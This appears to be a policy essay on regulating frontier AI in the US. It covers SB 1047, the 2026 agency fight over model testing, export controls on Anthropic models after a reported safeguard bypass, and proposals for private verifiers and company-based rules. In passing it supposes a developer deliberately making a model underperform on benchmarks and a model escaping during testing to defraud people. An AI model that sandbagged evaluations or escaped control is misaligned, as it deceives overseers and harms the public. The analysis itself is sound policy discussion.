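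But if the harm would be, say, 1,000 times as large as the benefit, approval makes sense only when the chance of harm is below about 0.1 percent, and even officials who weigh blame at 100 to 1 would be too lenient. Someone who thinks, as Mowshowitz does, that frontier AI could cause human extinction has good reason to want harm weighted more heavily. That weighting would be too cautious for AI tutors, and the danger in Ball's story is that one agency applies the same caution to both.

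Officials also may not always get less blame for delaying AI, since many politicians fear falling behind China. On May 21, 2026, President Trump canceled the signing of an order on testing frontier models before release. He said he worried it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

### What officials would need to know

Even officials who ignored blame would have to decide which models to regulate. Computing power is easy to measure, but thresholds based on it can miss reasoning models. SB 1047's original performance test could have covered such models regardless of how developers trained them, but Ball disliked it because it could reach startups. The test also relied on predicting a model's benchmark scores before training. Ball thought developers could forecast those scores reasonably well, but he doubted that they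 could foresee every specific capability, which made it hard to rule out hazardous ones in advance. Mowshowitz was less sure that developers could forecast the scores, and he worried that a developer might deliberately make its model score badly.

By July legislators had dropped the performance test from SB 1047. The bill then covered only models that exceeded the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, along with heavily fine-tuned versions of them. The change protected startups, but it would have left out a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Mowshowitz reported the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024).

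Ball's 2025 framework proposes regulating frontier companies rather than individual models. Oversight would then cover everything a company builds, including models it uses only internally, and a new training method would not create a gap in coverage. This approach also makes the knowledge problem easier than the one Hayek described, because a few companies hold much of what a regulator needs to know about frontier models. The regulator can question those companies, though it needs staff who can understand the answers.

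Legislators do not always provide the money a regulator needs for good staff and equipment. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces limits on exports of advanced AI chips. Both parties in Congress have often supported the limits, yet in 2025 he found the bureau short of money, dependent on outdated computer systems and at risk of a budget cut.

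The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (May 2026), Mowshowitz called it a severely underfunded $15 million pilot program. That is less than a sixth of SB 1047's $100 million threshold for a model's training cost. These budgets support Ball's view that a public regulator may lack the means to do its job. They are also evidence against the end of his 2024 story, in which legislators reward an ambitious agency with more staff.

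### The fight over who tests AI models

In spring 2026 federal agencies competed openly for control of AI testing. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and security officials wanted a larger role in judging models like it. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but the announcement disappeared from its website within days.

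Public choice economists would expect government agencies to compete for power, as US agencies have done over AI. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large new testing center under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials opposed it. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post article by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person describing the dispute as a "knife fight". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, told the Post that security officials were using the crisis to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington".

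Selfless officials could have had much the same disagreement, however. The National Security Agency (NSA) employs some of the government's best hackers, and Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes told a conference it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, noted that the NSA is not the place to find expertise on biological and chemical weapons, and concluded that intelligence agencies should help with the testing but not control it. The deleted announcement is better evidence that agencies were competing for authority, because it is hard to see how deleting it helped the public.

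The dispute only partly resembles Ball's 2024 story. Officials did try to widen their responsibilities, but they were responding to a real advance in hacking ability, and the pressure came from other parts of the government rather than from a threatened profession. The dispute fits the warning from Ball's reader somewhat better. The administration had left its civilian testing operation small, and when Mythos alarmed it, officials proposed something much more intrusive. Mowshowitz argued in May that people who preferred the Commerce Department's lighter approach should have strengthened it while they could.

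Testing remained formally voluntary. Mowshowitz quoted Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, as doubting that a company with no interest in federal contracts would accept CAISI's terms. If she is right, the government can use its purchasing power to influence AI companies without asking Congress for new authority. Mowshowitz himself thought companies agreed mainly because the tests barely slowed them down and helped them avoid a stricter system.

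Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that gave roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. Later that month the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing program and wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

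CAISI later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said the center still had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. Without published results, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the government's testers are too strict, too lenient or short of staff.

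## The 2026 federal restrictions and the alternatives to a government regulator

Safety advocates often accept much of the public choice case. Their main reply is that regulation frequently goes wrong, but leaving advanced AI unregulated would be worse. They argued this at length in April 2024 in the comments on a post by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, granted that competition may push AI companies to move too fast, but he expected governments to make matters worse. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent one and strong reasons to win arms races. Governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, and the result was a stagnant nuclear power industry and many nuclear weapons. Tabarrok thought AI rules would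 likewise slow useful products more than military ones.

Tabarrok also warned that successful advocacy can backfire. Environmentalists in the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews of projects' environmental effects. By his account, the law now exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, so it slows the move away from fossil fuels.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that people who want rules against AI catastrophe already know all this. He had left OpenAI partly because he expected the largest companies to escape the rules then under discussion. But he thought a world without rules was more likely to end in disaster, and he compared regulation to surgery on a patient who would probably die without it.

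### When a risky rule is worth having

A simple test helps to locate the disagreement. A rule is worth having if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*H* + *C*

where *q* is the chance that the rule works, *B* is the harm it then averts, *H* is the harm it does if it misfires, and *C* is the cost of complying with it. Suppose *q* is 0.3, *B* is 100 and *C* is 10. If *H* is 20, the rule passes, by 30 to 24. If *H* is 40, it fails, by 30 to 38.

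Kokotajlo's reply depends on *B* being enormous, and an enormous *B* does weaken complaints about compliance costs. If *B* and *H* are both ten times as large and *C* is still 10, the rule that failed now passes by 300 to 290. But if *H* is half of *B*, a rule with a 30 percent chance of working fails however large *B* is, because the harm it risks grows in proportion to the harm it might avert.

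The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this objection in a reply to Kokotajlo under Tabarrok's post. He thought the rules that the most pessimistic advocates favored might themselves cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. In his view, *H* could therefore be about as large as *B*. Kokotajlo answered that he did not want more regulation in general. At minimum, he wanted to make companies disclose what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing them safe, a requirement that is hard to turn into tyranny.

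Matthew Barnett, another commenter, estimated *C* for a one-year pause in AI development at about 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7 percent of people die each year and a pause might delay technology that would have saved them. This estimate is on the high side, since even very good AI would not prevent every death. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause at the right moment would improve humanity's chances by at least ten percentage points, which is far more than 0.7. But suppose a pause works only 30 percent of the time. It then averts three points of risk on average, or 2.3 after subtracting Barnett's 0.7. Since it fails the other 70 percent of the time, it is worth having only if a failed pause adds less than about 3.3 points of risk.

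Tabarrok's evidence mostly concerns regulation as a whole, so it is a poor guide to *q* for any particular rule. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter tlevin told Tabarrok that he had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly by default. To show that advocates should stop asking for specific rules, Tabarrok would have to explain why the environmental review law is a better guide than, say, the ban on leaded gasoline. Another commenter, Mjreard, pointed out that governments will probably regulate AI whether or not safety advocates take part. If advocates stay out, the rules will probably leave out their best ideas.

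### The restriction on Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. When the company wanted to add more organizations, the White House refused. Anthropic complied, although Mowshowitz noted in May that it was unclear whether any law gave officials a veto.

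President Trump's executive order of June 2 appeared to rule out a formal regulator. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) added that nothing in Section 3 authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework and decide which models it covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define those models.

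On June 9, before any framework was in place, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users worldwide.

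Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the problem was minor. In its tests, several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing center, considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the government forced a product off the market over a capability that customers could get elsewhere.

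On June 26 officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 they lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic's concessions went well beyond the original problem. In a letter described in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on releases of Fable, Mythos "and future models". Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models and computing power for testing them. It trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks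 harmless programming requests more often. One would expect this if officials get more blame for harm than for delay.

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

### Bad regulators or missing law

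Ball wrote *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, while the restriction was still in force and a few weeks before he started at OpenAI. He compared the episode to a country with no drug regulator suddenly banning one company's medicine after a few patients have side effects. He thought the government had gone within weeks from doing implausibly little about frontier AI to being incomprehensibly strict.

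Ball blamed politics more than technical error. Anthropic supported Democrats, disagreed with the administration about AI policy and was fighting the Department of War's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. For a company in that position, he wrote, "What the law says does not matter." By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and it did not, though he stressed that neither side had made much public. Officials then judged the severity of a technical flaw in a hurry, without much expertise and with a low opinion of the company.

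Mowshowitz had predicted something like this in May, before the order. He thought that requiring permission to release the most powerful models could be right, and might soon be necessary, if the rules were formal, narrow and hard to abuse. But opponents of regulation had treated even preliminary steps as tyranny, so the government had prepared nothing. He expected it to improvise under pressure, in ways that would favor well-connected companies.

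Public choice economists can fairly claim that officials behaved as their theory predicts. The officials used a broad power against a company they disliked, and gave it up in return for influence over future products. But they did this without an AI regulator. The government used its existing export controls, and no act of Congress defined when an AI model was too dangerous to release. Defeating proposals for a regulator had therefore not kept the government out of AI.

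This changes the comparison that Demsetz asked for, because the feasible alternative to a law on frontier models may be a series of improvised orders rather than a free market. Suppose those orders would do 10 units of harm, and a law would prevent them whether or not it achieved its other aims. The rule in the earlier example, which failed by 30 to 38, would then pass by 40 to 38.

Whether a law would prevent them depends on how Congress writes it. Ball wants one that binds officials as well as companies. His model is the Food and Drug Administration, which can reject a drug only on grounds set by Congress, must explain its decision in writing and is subject to appeal. A general disclaimer achieves little, as section 3(c) of the June order shows. It applied only to its own section and did not cover export controls, and section 5 barred anyone from enforcing the order against the government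 in court. A statute with the same gap would not have helped Anthropic. Appeals would not have helped much either, since few courts decide a case in 19 days. But officials who knew they would have to defend their reasons in court might have acted more carefully.

One of Ball's readers doubted that official approval would have protected Anthropic. The administration could have approved Fable and then acted against the company as soon as someone found a partial way around the safeguards. A good law would therefore have to limit how officials withdraw permission as well as how they grant it.

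### Private verifiers

Ball would leave technical judgments to private bodies, now called independent verification organizations. He thinks elected politicians should decide questions of fairness and how much risk to accept, but that they are badly placed to judge how serious a particular safeguard failure is.

Under Ball's 2025 plan, a government commission would license several of these organizations. An AI developer could choose one and submit to its standards and yearly audits. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm its customers caused by misusing a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

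He defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI to other basic technologies. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company just because the swindler used a phone. Lawsuits are also a wasteful way to compensate victims, who by most estimates receive only about half of the money. Still, the hospital in this report's first example would lose its claim against the developer whose model the attacker used. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in such claims and could get certified for $10 million. Joining would save it $40 million whether or not certification made anyone safer, so the plan's effect on safety depends on how well the verifiers do their job.

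Ball's safeguards address several problems that public choice economists raise. Because there would be several verifiers, a profession that feels threatened by AI would have no single office to lobby. The commission could license, investigate and remove verifiers but would have no broad power to write rules, which should make it harder for the commission to expand its role. To keep verifiers independent of the industry, lawmakers could require verifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, cap the number of staff hired from the industry and keep recent industry employees off verifiers' boards.

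He proposes collective punishment to prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers flock to the most lenient verifier. If a lax verifier overlooks a problem at one developer and a disaster follows, the commission can revoke the verifier's license, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known for leniency.

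The threat to revoke a verifier's license may not be credible, however. The United States has only about five to ten frontier developers, so each verifier might certify several of them. Revoking a license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and those companies would lobby hard against it. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct. A developer might reasonably conclude that the commission would almost never use it.

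Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, raised the more basic objection that developers would pay the organizations that check them, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top marks to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and an agency stricter than its competitors risked losing business. Stout also doubted that Ball's plan would shrink the state much, because verifiers would need government licenses and the power to demand confidential information.

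Collective punishment is Ball's best reply, since it gives a developer something to lose from choosing a lenient verifier. He also expects philanthropists to be willing to fund verifiers, which would make them less dependent on fees. A firmer solution would be for the commission to assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from an industry levy, so that leniency no longer brought in business. But developers could then no longer choose their verifiers, and Ball relies on that choice to hold down costs and encourage better methods.

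Stout would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, with companies monitoring who uses their most sensitive capabilities, perhaps through identity checks like those at banks. This approach suits dangers such as hacking, where a human attacker is responsible, but it does less about AI systems that cause harm without anyone intending it.

The plan would not have stopped the June restriction either, because protection from private lawsuits does not block an export order. An agreed way to judge safeguard failures might have made officials less alarmed. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Failures would be scored partly on how much they add to what existing tools can do. Companies are writing a standard that will be used to judge their own models, which is a good reason for somebody independent to check it.

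### Regulating companies instead of models

A law on frontier AI also has to specify whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, build on Ball's idea of covering companies, perhaps any that spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development in the past year or plan to in the current one.

They compare AI developers to banks. Unlike a drug, which does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, a safe financial product can suddenly become risky because of failures inside the bank. An AI developer can likewise cause harm that has little to do with any single model, for instance if spies steal its research secrets or an employee sabotages its safety systems.

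A threshold based on a company's total spending also leaves less to argue about. If a law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, someone has to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. A developer near the limit would push for whichever answer kept its model below it. If a law instead covered models that show dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Total spending is easier to measure and harder to hide. A spending threshold also applies to every company above it, whereas the June order singled out one.

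A high spending threshold could miss a small company that might build something dangerous. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system, which was among the best in the world in January 2025, though that figure leaves out a lot of earlier research.

### Disclosure and preparation

Critics of AI regulation sometimes support targeted rules only in theory. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, criticized writers who agree that catastrophic risks need legislation but oppose each bill that appears. Ball is a partial exception, because he opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, the California law that followed it.

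SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who work on those risks if they report a danger. It comes close to the disclosure Kokotajlo asked for in 2024, so a leading critic of AI regulation and a leading advocate of it have arrived at nearly the same minimum requirements. The law codifies what large developers already did, but writing and publishing a policy costs little compared with the audits and tests that might keep smaller rivals out.

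Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would build on laws like this. They want governments to avoid burdensome rules for now but prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Preparing means collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts, all of which takes years. They also favor conditional rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears.

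The burden on companies could be very small. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Winter and Bullock warned in their April 2026 essay that an unprepared government might eventually respond with clumsy and overly harsh regulation. The export controls came less than two months later. The forecast deserves some credit, though better-informed officials might still have wanted to punish Anthropic.

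Their proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend almost unlimited money on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted could pay for itself many times over, given how much is at stake. That holds if an expensive new office does nothing worse than waste money, which Ball disputed in his 2024 story about an idle agency. Winter and Bullock would limit such an agency's powers and make it answer to Congress and the White House. But in June 2026 the threat to Anthropic came from the administration, so limits set by Congress would matter more than supervision by the president.
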